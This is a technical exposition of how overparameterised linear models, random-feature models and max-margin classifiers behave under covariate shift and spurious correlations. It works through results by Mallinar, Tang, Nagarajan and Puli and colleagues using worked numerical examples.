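In each sum, the first number comes from the signal direction. With 2,000 weak directions, moving variance towards the signal more than halves the error, and moving it towards the weak directions nearly doubles it. With 100,000 weak directions, both effects reverse. The memorised noise is then spread so thinly that it adds very little error. Most of the error comes from the signal coefficient being slightly wrong, which adds more error when the signal varies more.

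### Beneficial and harmful shifts

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, proved a general version of this calculation. With k strong directions, training variances λⱼ and test variances λ̃ⱼ, the part of the error that comes from label noise is, up to constant factors and per unit of noise variance,

(1/n) Σ_{j≤k} λ̃ⱼ/λⱼ + n Σ_{j>k} λ̃ⱼλⱼ / (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)².

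Without a shift, this gives 0.01 and 100/p for the example above. The formula assumes that the labels follow a linear model and that the training and test covariances have the same axes. It also assumes that the standardised inputs are independent across directions and don't have heavy tails, and that the total variance of the weak directions is more than n times the largest variance among them. The error also includes a bias from shrinking the true coefficients. The paper's upper and lower bounds on this bias are further apart, but in its experiments the bias was negligible when the training covariance allowed benign overfitting.

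If the shift multiplies the variance of every strong direction by α and of every weak direction by β, the two sums become roughly αk/n and βn/R. R is the effective number of weak directions, calculated as the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. The shift is beneficial if both factors are at most 1 and at least one is below 1, and harmful if both are at least 1 and at least one is above 1. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, the result depends on how n/R compares with k/n. Mallinar and colleagues call overparameterisation mild when the weak directions dominate the change in error and severe when the strong ones do. They simulated 60 examples with ten strong directions, doubled the strong variances and cut the weak ones to a tenth. As they added dimensions beyond the number of examples, the shift went from beneficial to harmful, as in the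 table.

Overparameterisation therefore protects against only one kind of shift. The noise error can still vanish as n grows if β increases with n, provided β stays well below R/n. Adding weak directions raises this limit but not the limit on α, which is n/k.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples, the networks responded to shifts much as the linear interpolator did. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than there were examples, the networks performed worse under both kinds of shift than on unshifted data, although the supposedly beneficial shift did less damage. The width of the hidden layers did not affect either pattern. So even a network with millions of parameters falls outside the regime where the linear theory predicted its behaviour if its inputs are low-dimensional.

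### Large shifts into weak directions

The assumption of shared axes is restrictive, since real shifts can rotate the covariance as well as stretch it. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, proved bounds for any test covariance. They studied ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared training error and becomes minimum-norm interpolation as λ goes to zero. Their bound on the noise error is a constant times

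T/n + (n/R) · tr(SW)/tr(S²),

again per unit of noise variance. T is the total test variance in the strong directions, after rescaling each to have variance 1 in training. S and W are the training and test covariances of the weak directions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the weak directions all have the same variance in training, the last factor is the ratio of their total test variance to their total training variance, however the test data distribute variance among them. Training must spread the noise over many weak directions, but the test inputs can concentrate in a few of them, because those few contain only a small share of the memorised noise. The bound on the bias does depend on the largest test variance in any weak direction, relative to the largest in training, but having more weak directions reduces this effect too.

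Tang and colleagues simulated minimum-norm interpolation with ten strong directions and n² weak ones, raising either T's largest component or the weak-direction factor to 5, 25 and 100. The error was larger for larger shifts, but it always fell roughly as 1/n.

These guarantees require the total variance in the weak directions to be comparable at test time to what it was in training. If every direction in the earlier example had variance 1 at test time, the weak coefficients would add their full sum of squares to the error, which would be about 100 instead of 0.06 or less. Principal component regression would avoid this because it regresses only on the k directions with the most variance in the training inputs and gives every other direction a coefficient of zero. Its error in the example would be a few hundredths.

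Tang and colleagues proved a separation of this kind for a different dataset. It has k directions of variance 1, which contain all the signal, and about √n directions whose variance is proportional to 1/√n. At test time all of them have variance 1. No choice of ridge penalty then brings the error below a constant times 1/√n, while principal component regression achieves 1/n, because ridge applies the same penalty to every direction. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1 and the noise has variance 1. A penalty λ then adds about (λ/n)² to the error by shrinking the signal coefficients, and noise in the coefficients of the low-variance directions adds about n/(√n + λ)². Raising λ increases the first term and reduces the second, and the best compromise, λ = n^0.75, makes both about 1/√n. In simulations, the error fell as n^−0.48 at best for ridge and as n^−0.99 for principal component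 regression.

That dataset has fewer active directions than examples, so no linear model can fit noisy labels exactly. The theorem is about the limits of ridge and does not directly show that interpolation fails. The other method also requires the signal to lie mainly in the strong directions and a clear gap in variance to separate these from the rest.

### From squared error to accuracy

Classification accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, and this changes the conclusions about shifts. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the true label is the sign of a single direction. Let s be the standard deviation of that direction times its estimated coefficient, and let c be the standard deviation of everything else in the output. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's error is then

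(1/π) arctan(c/s).

The formula holds for any weights with s > 0, so it covers the max-margin classifier whether or not the classifier interpolates. It also holds with the test variances in place of the training variances. If the signal's variance is multiplied by α and all the other variances by β, the ratio c/s is multiplied by √(β/α). Accuracy therefore always rises when variance moves towards the signal and falls when it moves towards the weak directions. The reversal in the table disappears because doubling the signal coefficient's error does no harm when the signal also doubles.

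The example becomes a classification problem if each training label is the sign of the signal, without noise. With 2,000 weak directions, the minimum-norm interpolator misclassifies about 5% of points before any shift, 1% after the shift towards the signal and 10% after the shift towards the weak directions. With 100,000 weak directions, the figures are 0.8%, 0.2% and 1.5%.

Here the max-margin classifier differs from the interpolator. The interpolator's signal coefficient is about 0.8, so about a fifth of examples, those with a signal beyond ±1.25, would have a margin above 1 if left out of the fit. The max-margin classifier can leave those margins above 1. Its signal coefficient is about 2.4, only a third of the examples are support vectors, and with 2,000 weak directions it misclassifies about 1% of unshifted data, compared with the interpolator's 5%. With clean labels, then, the max-margin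 classifier does better than the interpolator once the two are no longer equivalent.

The same conflict between accurate regression and the equivalence appears in a family of datasets that Muthukumar and colleagues analysed. One version has n^1.5 features, of which √n are strong and together account for a share n^−q of the total variance. As n grows, the interpolator's regression error vanishes if q is below 0.5, and its classification error vanishes if q is below 0.75. But the condition of Hsu and colleagues for the equivalence holds only when q is above 0.5, so in this family the equivalence theorem never applies where interpolation gives accurate regression. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the max-margin classifier equals the interpolator and classifies well, although the interpolator's regression error is no better than that of always predicting zero. The covariate-shift bounds above are informative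 when the strong directions dominate, so they do not transfer to max-margin classifiers through that theorem, and the formula for classification error is a firmer basis for conclusions about those classifiers.

Some evidence from images agrees with the formula. Mallinar and colleagues fitted a linear interpolator to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on blurred and noisy copies of the test images. Blurring reduced the variance in the weak directions, and accuracy rose above that on clean images, while noise increased the variance in those directions and accuracy fell.

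Their test with both corruptions together is harder to interpret, because it lowered the variance in strong directions and raised it in weak ones. The formula predicts lower accuracy, but Mallinar and colleagues found that accuracy rose in the run they call severely overparameterised and fell in the one they call mildly overparameterised. Blur may not change all the strong directions equally, which could explain the rise. Their text also gives 2,000 training images for the severe case and 500 for the mild one. By their own definition, fewer images should mean more overparameterisation, so the names of the two cases may be swapped.

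### Adding parameters without adding input dimensions

In a linear model, the number of parameters equals the number of input dimensions. Random-feature models separate the two by passing the inputs through a fixed random layer and training only the weights on its outputs. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculated the error of such models under covariate shift in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021). For Gaussian inputs in the high-dimensional limit, they proved that once the model is overparameterised, adding parameters never increases the error, bias or variance. They also found that in the limit of infinitely many parameters, the best regularisation strength does not depend on the shift.

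In *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), Hao, Lin and colleagues studied random features with ReLU units. Under conditions for benign overfitting, the excess loss goes to zero on data like the training data but stays above a positive constant on shifted data. Adding more parameters can reduce the loss on shifted data considerably. They also offer an explanation for why averaging several models often improves accuracy under a shift. Tang and colleagues describe the shift in that work as a translation of the features by a constant, with the covariance unchanged, which is a narrow class of shifts.

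### Correlations that reverse

None of the models in these papers contains a feature whose relation to the label reverses. The papers' favourable results cover cases where the signal lies mostly in strong directions and the weak directions only absorb noise. With a spurious feature, that is no longer true, even if the label depends only on the core feature.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, the label equals the core feature, and the two features have a correlation of 0.98 in training. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances of 1.98 and 0.02. If the correlation changes to −0.98 at test time, these variances swap. This is formally a covariate shift, because the relation between the full input and the label hasn't changed, but half of the squared length of the true coefficient vector lies in the direction of the difference, which hardly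 varied in training.

With 100 examples and the same weak directions as before, minimum-norm interpolation recovers 99.5% of the coefficient on the sum but only two thirds of the coefficient on the difference. It therefore puts a weight of 0.83 on the core feature and 0.16 on the spurious one. The total squared norm, including the weak coefficients that complete the fit, is 0.83, compared with 1 for a fit that uses only the core feature. The reversal raises the squared error almost 100-fold, from 0.0011 to 0.11.

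## Coloured digits and a four-point dataset

In the regression example with the reversed correlation, the core feature determined the label, yet the smallest-norm fit still put some weight on the spurious feature. The two features were almost proportional in training, so the data barely distinguished them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied whether classifiers still rely on a spurious feature in tasks without this complication. They found two ways this happens: gradient descent stops long before it reaches a max-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature, or the max-margin classifier itself relies on that feature.

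Earlier theory explained reliance on a spurious feature in two main ways. The core feature may be noisy, as in blurred photographs of cows and camels, or both features may predict the label perfectly, with the spurious one simpler to learn. Neither explanation fits clear photographs in which only the background is sometimes misleading.

### Five constraints on an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues call a task easy to learn if it meets five constraints, each of which excludes a simpler reason for failure.

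1. The core features determine the label, in training and at test time.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and at test time.
3. Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent.
4. The spurious feature is a single number, and in training it takes only the values −B and +B.
5. The core and spurious features are separate coordinates of the input. (A rotation of the input makes no difference, because the max-margin problem treats all directions alike.)

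The first constraint excludes the blurred photographs. Small datasets show what can go wrong without each of the other constraints. If the distribution of the core features changes at test time, errors can occur without any spurious feature. Suppose the true boundary is at −0.5, but every training example has a core feature of ±2 or ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, so it misclassifies positive test examples at −0.4.

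When the core and spurious features depend on each other, using both can give a wider margin. For instance, suppose the two features always add up to the label, and the core feature times the label ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a margin of 0.2. Weighting both features equally gives a margin of 0.71, so the max-margin classifier uses both.

Many weak spurious features can together predict the label as well as one strong feature. If there are 10,000 of them and each matches the sign of the label in 55% of examples, their sum has the right sign in practically every example. If the core feature equals the label, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious features a combined weight at least about five times that of the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues created a similar setup by adding a second image channel to MNIST digits, with faint pixels that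 each agreed with the label slightly more often than not. When they reversed all these pixels at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

The fifth constraint excludes inputs that mix the two kinds of feature. Suppose one coordinate is the core feature, equal to the label, and the other is the core feature plus a spurious one of ±0.5. The second coordinate has the right sign in every example, and the max-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4), so the spurious feature gets a weight of 0.4. To test a similar case, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 images with a line drawn across the third colour channel, regardless of the label. Making the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might, lowered accuracy by at least 27 percentage points. In a control experiment, they removed the picture from that channel and left only the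 line, and the line's brightness then had no effect on accuracy.

A task with coloured digits meets all five constraints, and the max-margin classifier still fails on it. Nagarajan and colleagues divided MNIST into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and passed each image through a fixed layer of 50,000 random ReLU units. A linear classifier on these units can separate the classes when there are at most 6,400 training images. They then appended a number, +100 or −100, to represent a background colour, with a magnitude about a tenth of the norm of the rest of the input. In training, the colour agreed with the label with probability p, independently of which digit the image showed. At test time it always disagreed. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as p rose from 0.5 to 1. They found similar drops with two classes from CIFAR-10.

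### Four points on which the max-margin classifier succeeds

The simplest easy task gives the opposite result. The core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature is yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, where 0.5 ≤ p < 1. The training examples lie at only four points, which correspond to cows on grass, camels on sand, and the rarer cows on sand and camels on grass.

Multiplying each example by its label leaves two points, (1, B) for the majority and (1, −B) for the minority. If u is the weight on the core feature and v the weight on the spurious one, the max-margin problem is to minimise u² + v² subject to

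u + Bv ≥ 1 and u − Bv ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives u ≥ 1, and u = 1 with v = 0 satisfies both, so the solution is (1, 0) for any p below 1. A single minority example is enough to remove all reliance on the spurious feature. The second constraint disappears only when p = 1, and the solution for B = 1 is then (0.5, 0.5).

Here the max-margin bias helps. For B = 1, the weights (1, 0.9) also classify all the training examples correctly. But if the spurious feature doubles in size at test time and disagrees with the label, they give a margin of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and misclassify the example. The weights (1, 0) classify correctly regardless of the spurious feature's value.

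### The statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches (1, 0) very slowly. With exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps from a start at zero, the spurious weight changes at the rate

dv/dt = B e^(−u) (p e^(−Bv) − (1 − p) e^(Bv)).

At the start, the bracket is 2p − 1. The majority outnumbers the minority, so the first steps add spurious weight in proportion to the correlation. The bracket reaches zero at

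v = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2B).

The spurious weight approaches this value from below, while the core weight u grows like ln t, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies. The three-point dataset of Wang, Min and Wu is the same case with p = 2/3.

For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly:

u + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and u − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Substituting values of p and t into these formulas gives the ratios v/u below, which the paper itself does not list.

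| Share of majority examples, p | v/u at t = 1,000 | v/u at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Nagarajan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 in their simulation with logistic loss, so t = 1,000 corresponds to a million steps. Their plots show the spurious component levelling off at a value that increases with p, although it should eventually fall to zero.

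Their Theorem 2 covers every easy task in which the core features are distributed identically in the majority and minority groups of the training set. It bounds the spurious feature's contribution to the output, divided by that of the core features, between constant multiples of

ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

For p = 0.9, these expressions equal 0.05 and 0.32 at t = 1,000, and 0.03 and 0.16 at t = 1,000,000. The exact ratios, 0.17 and 0.08, are about half the upper expression. The theorem establishes the 1/ln t rate for a large class of datasets, but its bounds are further apart when the correlation is strong, because the numerator of the upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, while that of the lower bound never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

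Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance in numbers a statistical skew. On the four points, it narrows the margin without causing errors. At t = 1,000 with p = 0.9, the minority points lie 0.82 from the boundary and the majority points 1.15, compared with 1 for both under the max-margin classifier. The classifier still labels every example correctly when the correlation is reversed at test time. It makes an error only when the spurious feature disagrees with the label and is at least 5.8 times as large as in training, or 12 times as large at t = 1,000,000. If the core features varied more, the same tilt could misclassify a test example that lies closer to the boundary than any training example, even if its spurious feature were no larger than in training.

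In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Nagarajan illustrates this case with 90 majority and 10 minority examples and attributes the failure to stopping gradient descent after a finite time, not to the max-margin bias.

### The geometric skew

The core features of the four points all lie at the same distance from the boundary, whereas some digits are much harder to separate than others, and a larger sample contains more of the hard ones. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the random features without the colour and found that the norm needed for margins of at least 1 grew with the number of training images. The minority group is a small sample, so fitting it alone takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. They call the gap between these two norms a geometric skew.

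A one-dimensional core feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose its product with the label is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and the spurious feature is ±1. If 990 of 1,000 training examples belong to the majority and 10 to the minority, the nearest majority example is typically about 0.001 from the boundary of a core-only classifier, and the nearest minority example about 0.09 from it. Without an intercept, this classifier needs a weight of about 1,000 to give every example a margin of at least 1, but a weight of about 11 would be enough for the minority examples alone.

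A spurious weight v adds v to every majority margin and subtracts v from every minority margin. The constraints for the two nearest examples are therefore

0.001u + v ≥ 1 and 0.09u − v ≥ 1.

Adding them gives u ≥ 22, and the smallest-norm solution is u = 22 with v = 0.98, which has a norm of 22 instead of 1,000. The classifier uses the spurious feature for its margin on the hard majority examples, and uses the core feature mainly to outweigh the spurious one on the minority examples.

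If the spurious feature disagrees with the label in every test example, this classifier gets an example wrong whenever the core feature times the label is below 0.98/22, or about 0.045. Such examples make up between 4% and 5% of the test set, although the spurious feature is no larger than in training and the core-only classifier would make no errors. With 500 training examples in each group, the nearest example in either group would lie about 0.002 from the core-only boundary, and the error after reversal would typically be about 0.1%. Unlike in the statistical case, further training does not help, because the max-margin solution itself relies on the spurious feature.

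Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues makes the argument general. Let κ be the smallest norm that gives the minority margins of at least 1 using core features only, divided by the smallest such norm for the whole training set. For B = 1, the max-margin classifier's spurious weight satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ v ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound comes from comparing the max-margin classifier with another classifier. Let N be the norm of the smallest core weights that fit the minority. Doubling these weights and adding a spurious weight of 1 gives a classifier of norm √(4N² + 1). Its margin on each minority example is at least 2 − 1 = 1. On each majority example, the spurious feature alone gives a margin of 1, so the total is at least 1 provided the core weights do not put the example on the wrong side. If the max-margin classifier has a spurious weight v between 0 and 1, its core features must contribute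 a margin of at least 1 − v on every example, which requires a norm of at least (1 − v)N/κ. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of any classifier with a margin of at least 1 on every example, so (1 − v)N/κ cannot exceed √(4N² + 1). When N is large, v is therefore at least about 1 − 2κ.

The upper bound follows because a positive v lowers every minority margin, so the core weights must give minority examples margins of at least 1 + v. This requires a norm of at least (1 + v)N, which cannot exceed N/κ, the norm of the best core-only classifier.

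At κ = 0.04, the stated bounds put v between 0.6 and 24. The upper bound is almost useless there, but the proof supports a much higher lower bound, about 0.92 for large N. At κ = 0.9, the lower bound is negative and so uninformative, while the upper bound limits v to 0.11. In the example with 10 minority examples, κ is 0.011, and the sharper lower bound of 0.98 almost exactly matches the solution. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not try to make the bounds tight.

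The full theorem also requires the minority's norm to be less than about half the majority's, and B times the norm for the whole training set to be large. If B is very small, using the spurious feature takes a large weight and saves little norm. The proviso about the majority matters because weights that fit the minority could misclassify majority examples, though adding this requirement hardly changed the norm in the paper's experiments.

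The theorem bounds the spurious weight v, which does not determine the error rate. Nagarajan and colleagues regard a v close to 1 as a serious vulnerability because reversing the spurious feature then lowers a margin of about 1 by about 2. That is true of examples near the boundary, but many test examples can have larger margins. In the example with v = 0.98, a core feature of 0.5 contributes 11 to a test example's output, so subtracting 0.98 hardly matters. If the nearest examples in the two groups were at 0.001 and 0.003, the spurious weight would be 0.5, yet only 0.1% of examples would be wrong after a reversal. The accuracy lost depends on how many test examples have core outputs smaller than the spurious contribution.

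### Obesity records, coloured lines and tinted pets

One test of the linear theory that reports exact accuracies uses health records instead of images. The task is to predict whether a person has a low or high level of obesity from 20 features, including height, weight and habits. Nagarajan and colleagues chose public transport use as the spurious feature, which was almost uncorrelated with the label in the original data. A max-margin classifier trained on those data put 0.8% of its weight norm on this feature and made no errors on the test set.

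They then selected a biased training set of 591 people, in which public transport use matched the label for 581 and did not for the other 10. The spurious weight rose to 12% of the norm. Test accuracy was 99.5% for people whose transport use matched the label and 57.2% for the rest. They also confirmed that the norm needed to fit the other features grows with sample size, as the explanation requires. Selecting the training set by transport use does not make that feature independent of the other features for people with the same label, so the data may not meet the third constraint. Dependence between features could therefore account for some of the drop in accuracy.

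The experiments with neural networks are further from the theory, because the max-margin norm has no clear equivalent in a network. To test whether larger training sets are harder to fit, Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights travel from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of training images for a fully connected network on MNIST. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it levelled off with Adam and a decaying learning rate, but kept growing with plain stochastic gradient descent and a constant learning rate. They consider the comparison with a constant rate fairer, since the decay itself limits how far the weights can move. The distance still depends on the training method as well as the data.

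One of their image tasks extends the cows and camels example to ten classes. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own colour pattern and drew coloured lines through the images. Half of the training images had their own class's pattern, and the rest had one of the other nine. When the patterns no longer matched the classes at test time, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 10 points or more. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to the geometric skew, because fitting more images takes larger weights. But they acknowledge that a network trained by gradient descent is probably subject to both skews, and this experiment does not separate them.

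A second task has no visible spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green regardless of the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images (0.1%) were green, but all the test images were green. The ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

They explain this using the sum and the difference of the two colour channels. For an original image g, a blue-tinted copy has 0.95g in the blue channel and 0.05g in the green one, and a green-tinted copy has these values swapped. The sum of the channels is always g, which makes it a core feature. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9g for a blue image and −0.9g for a green one. A direction that separates cats from dogs in g therefore also separates them in the difference, but with the sign reversed for green images. Using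 the difference as well as the sum lets the classifier fit the blue majority with smaller weights.

That argument explains why a classifier would use the difference, but using it does not by itself cause errors in a linear model. Suppose a max-margin classifier without an intercept is trained only on blue images. It puts weights of 0.95h on the blue channel and 0.05h on the green one, for some direction h. Its output is 0.905 h·g on a blue image and 0.095 h·g on a green one, which is about a tenth as large but has the same sign. Errors require something else, such as an intercept that does not shrink with the rest of the output, or the nonlinearity of the network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a rare tint can hurt a network than that the linear mechanism is responsible.

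### Duplicated images

To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues changed the number of examples in each group without changing where the examples lie. They took 30,000 MNIST images and made two copies of each, adding a spurious second channel that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed a control set with no skew of either kind. For the skewed set, they duplicated majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one, giving 330,000 images in total.

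Duplicating an example adds no new constraint to the max-margin problem, so both sets have the same max-margin classifier. Any difference between the trained networks must come from how gradient descent reaches its solution in a limited time. The fully connected network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the size of the spurious feature or its correlation with the label changed. The skewed set also gives 5.5 times as many gradient steps for the same number of epochs. Under the four-point theory, more steps should reduce reliance on the spurious feature, so the extra training cannot easily explain the larger loss of accuracy.

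Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the coloured lines. They made a control set of 50,000 images by pairing each of 5,000 distinct images with each of the ten patterns. They then duplicated the images whose pattern matched their class, which gave a skewed set of about 410,000 matching and 45,000 non-matching images. The ResNet trained on the skewed set was again less robust than the one trained on the control set. The control ResNet was not fully robust either, although its data had neither kind of skew. The researchers suspect that neural networks also fail for other reasons specific to how they learn.

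They found the same slow convergence in the obesity data. The two groups had equal numbers of distinct examples, and duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one dataset and 85% in another. A linear classifier trained for up to 10,000 epochs still had a clear spurious component long after it had fitted all 500 training examples. The component shrank more slowly in the 85% dataset.

### What the two skews leave open

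The geometric argument depends on norms growing with sample size, which Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge they do not explain. They suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples. The evenly spread core feature above behaves this way, but norms may grow for a different reason on image data, and the example does not show how fast the norm should grow for a given dataset.

For linear classifiers on easy tasks, the upper bounds in both theorems shrink to zero when the corresponding skew disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the two skews probably cover every way of failing in that setting, though Puli and colleagues later objected to this account. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend the claim to harder tasks or deep networks. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva report evidence against such an extension in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution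 Generalization Performance*. They built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could conceive of between interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse on data from a new distribution than on data like the training set.

When the skews are the cause, each needs a different remedy. Oversampling the minority examples until the groups have equal weight removes the statistical skew. On the four points, this makes p effectively 0.5, so the spurious weight stays at zero from the first step. Oversampling doesn't change the max-margin classifier, so it cannot correct a geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay, a penalty on the norm of the weights, to speed up convergence, but a fixed penalty leaves some of the tilt. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, adding 0.0005(u² + v²) to the exponential loss gives a minimum with v/u at about 0.19, slightly higher than the ratio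 under plain gradient descent at t = 1,000.

For the geometric skew, they propose multiplying the minority's margins by a constant below 1 before maximising the smallest margin, which makes the minority harder to fit. In the example with 10 minority examples, multiplying by 0.011, the ratio of the two norms, makes the spurious weight exactly zero. A smaller constant would make the weight negative, so the classifier would rely on the spurious feature in the opposite direction. Nagarajan recommends combining this kind of adjustment with repeated sampling of minority examples, because each addresses only one of the skews.

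Both methods require someone to identify the minority examples. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) interpreted existing algorithms as remedies for the two skews and evaluated them on several image datasets. They found that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations, so balancing the labelled groups can leave other skews in place.

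## A perfect feature, a larger shortcut and many noise dimensions

Nagarajan and colleagues did not explain why fitting more examples takes larger weights. One possible reason is memorisation. If the inputs contain enough irrelevant detail, a classifier can use it to fit a few awkward examples individually, but this gets harder as the sample grows. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear task in which this matters. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, the spurious feature (which the paper calls a shortcut) is larger but sometimes wrong, and the remaining inputs are noise.

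### The task and one training run

Each input is x = (Bz, y, δ). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it appears in the input as the core feature. The spurious feature z is also +1 or −1, and it equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test time. It is multiplied by B > 1, which makes it larger than the core feature. The noise δ consists of d − 2 standard normal values, independent of each other and of the label.

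A linear classifier has a weight w_y on the core feature, a weight w_z on the spurious feature and a vector of noise weights. Setting w_y to 1 and the other weights to zero gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and this classifier is always correct, whatever the value of z.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. It classified all the training examples correctly, with a training loss around 10⁻⁹, but scored below 40% on the test set. Its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority group, where z agrees with the label, and about 30% on the minority group. Puli and colleagues conclude that the model used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the noise of the minority examples, which they attribute to the max-margin bias.

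### Theorem 1 and its proof

Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for n training examples, k of which belong to the minority. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the classifier has

B w_z > w_y

whenever n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k).

The two sides of the inequality are what the spurious and core features contribute to the output. On a new minority example these contributions have opposite signs, so the margin is normally distributed with mean w_y − B w_z, which is negative. Accuracy on the minority is therefore below 50%.

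The proof constructs a small-norm classifier that ignores the core feature. A spurious weight of 1/B gives each majority example a margin of 1 and each minority example a margin of −1. To correct the minority margins, the classifier sets its noise weights to 2/d times the sum of the k minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. Each noise vector has a squared length of about d, so each minority example's own noise raises its margin by about 2, to about 1.

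The repair hardly affects the majority if d is large enough. A majority example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so their inner product is typically about √(kd), and the example's margin changes by about 2√(k/d). For fixed k, before scaling, the gain from an example's own noise grows like d, while the disturbance to the others grows only like √d.

If the disturbance is negligible, the squared norm of this classifier is about

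4k/d + 1/B².

With d = 10,000, k = 100 and B = 10, this is 0.05 for the classifier that memorises the 100 exceptions. It is 1, or 20 times larger, for the classifier that uses only the core feature, which is always right.

Showing that the core-only classifier costs more is not enough, because a classifier could rely mainly on the core feature and still save some norm with noise. The proof therefore bounds the norm of every classifier with w_y ≥ B w_z. Take all k minority examples and 9k from the majority, and average their margins. The core feature contributes w_y to this average and the spurious feature 0.8 B w_z, which together are at most 1.8 w_y. The average noise vector has a length of about √(d/(10k)), since independent noise mostly cancels. The average margin must be at least 1, which requires a squared norm of at least

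1 / (4 + d/(10k)).

This is 0.07 in the example, still more than 0.05. When d is much larger than k, the bound is about 10k/d, while memorising the minority takes about 4k/d plus a small contribution from the spurious weight. The condition k < n/10 is needed because the averaging uses 10k examples.

### How strict the conditions are

The appendix derives values for the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. C₂ is about 0.69 and N₀ imposes no real restriction, but C₁ is about 5.6 million. With 1,000 training examples, the theorem requires about 45 million dimensions if there is one minority example and more than four billion if there are 99.

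The constant is so large because the proof works only if the random fluctuations are small. After allowing for the spurious weight, it compares 6k/d with 6.67k/d, and the fluctuations must together fit within that gap.

The reported run had 300 dimensions and about 100 minority examples. It satisfies the condition on B, which only has to exceed about 1.2. The chance that k was below 100 is about one half, since the number of minority examples varies by about 9 from one sample to the next. The run fails the condition on d by a factor of more than ten million.

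A sufficient condition can be far stricter than necessary, but the construction in the proof also fails for this run. With k = 100 and d = 300, the noise weights alone have a squared norm of 4k/d = 1.33, more than that of the whole core-only classifier. They also disturb the majority margins by about 1.15, more than the margin of 1 that the spurious feature provides.

Puli and colleagues derive a corollary for models with fewer parameters than examples. If d = τn for some τ below 1, the result still holds for every k below both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log(3n)). The failure can therefore occur without overparameterisation, to which earlier work had attributed it. However, the corollary proves this only for extreme imbalances. With the constant from the appendix, it needs about 110 million training examples before it covers even one minority example. It never applies when the minority is a fixed 10%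 of the data, because the permitted share is tiny and shrinks as n grows.

### Where the max-margin classifier starts to fail

The max-margin classifier for this task can be worked out more precisely. Suppose that the spurious feature and the noise, without the core feature, can give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let N be the smallest norm that achieves this. A core weight of c then leaves a margin of 1 − c for the other weights to supply, at a squared norm of (1 − c)²N². The total, c² + (1 − c)²N², is smallest at

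c = N² / (1 + N²).

N is small when small weights are enough to memorise the data, and the core weight is then close to 0. It rises towards 1 as memorisation requires larger weights and N grows. If the noise and the spurious feature cannot separate the data at all, the max-margin classifier uses only the core feature.

For Gaussian noise, a standard approximation for large n and d gives N. Suppose we replace the noise weights with a random vector of length r and measure how far each margin falls short of 1. If the mean squared shortfall is at most r² times the number of noise dimensions per example, then some noise weights of length r can bring every margin up to 1. For 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, and B = 10, this calculation gives the following approximate values, which do not come from the paper.

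| Dimensions, d | Core contribution, w_y | Spurious contribution, B w_z | Test accuracy, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% / 100% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100% / 100% |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 99% / 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 99% / 33% |
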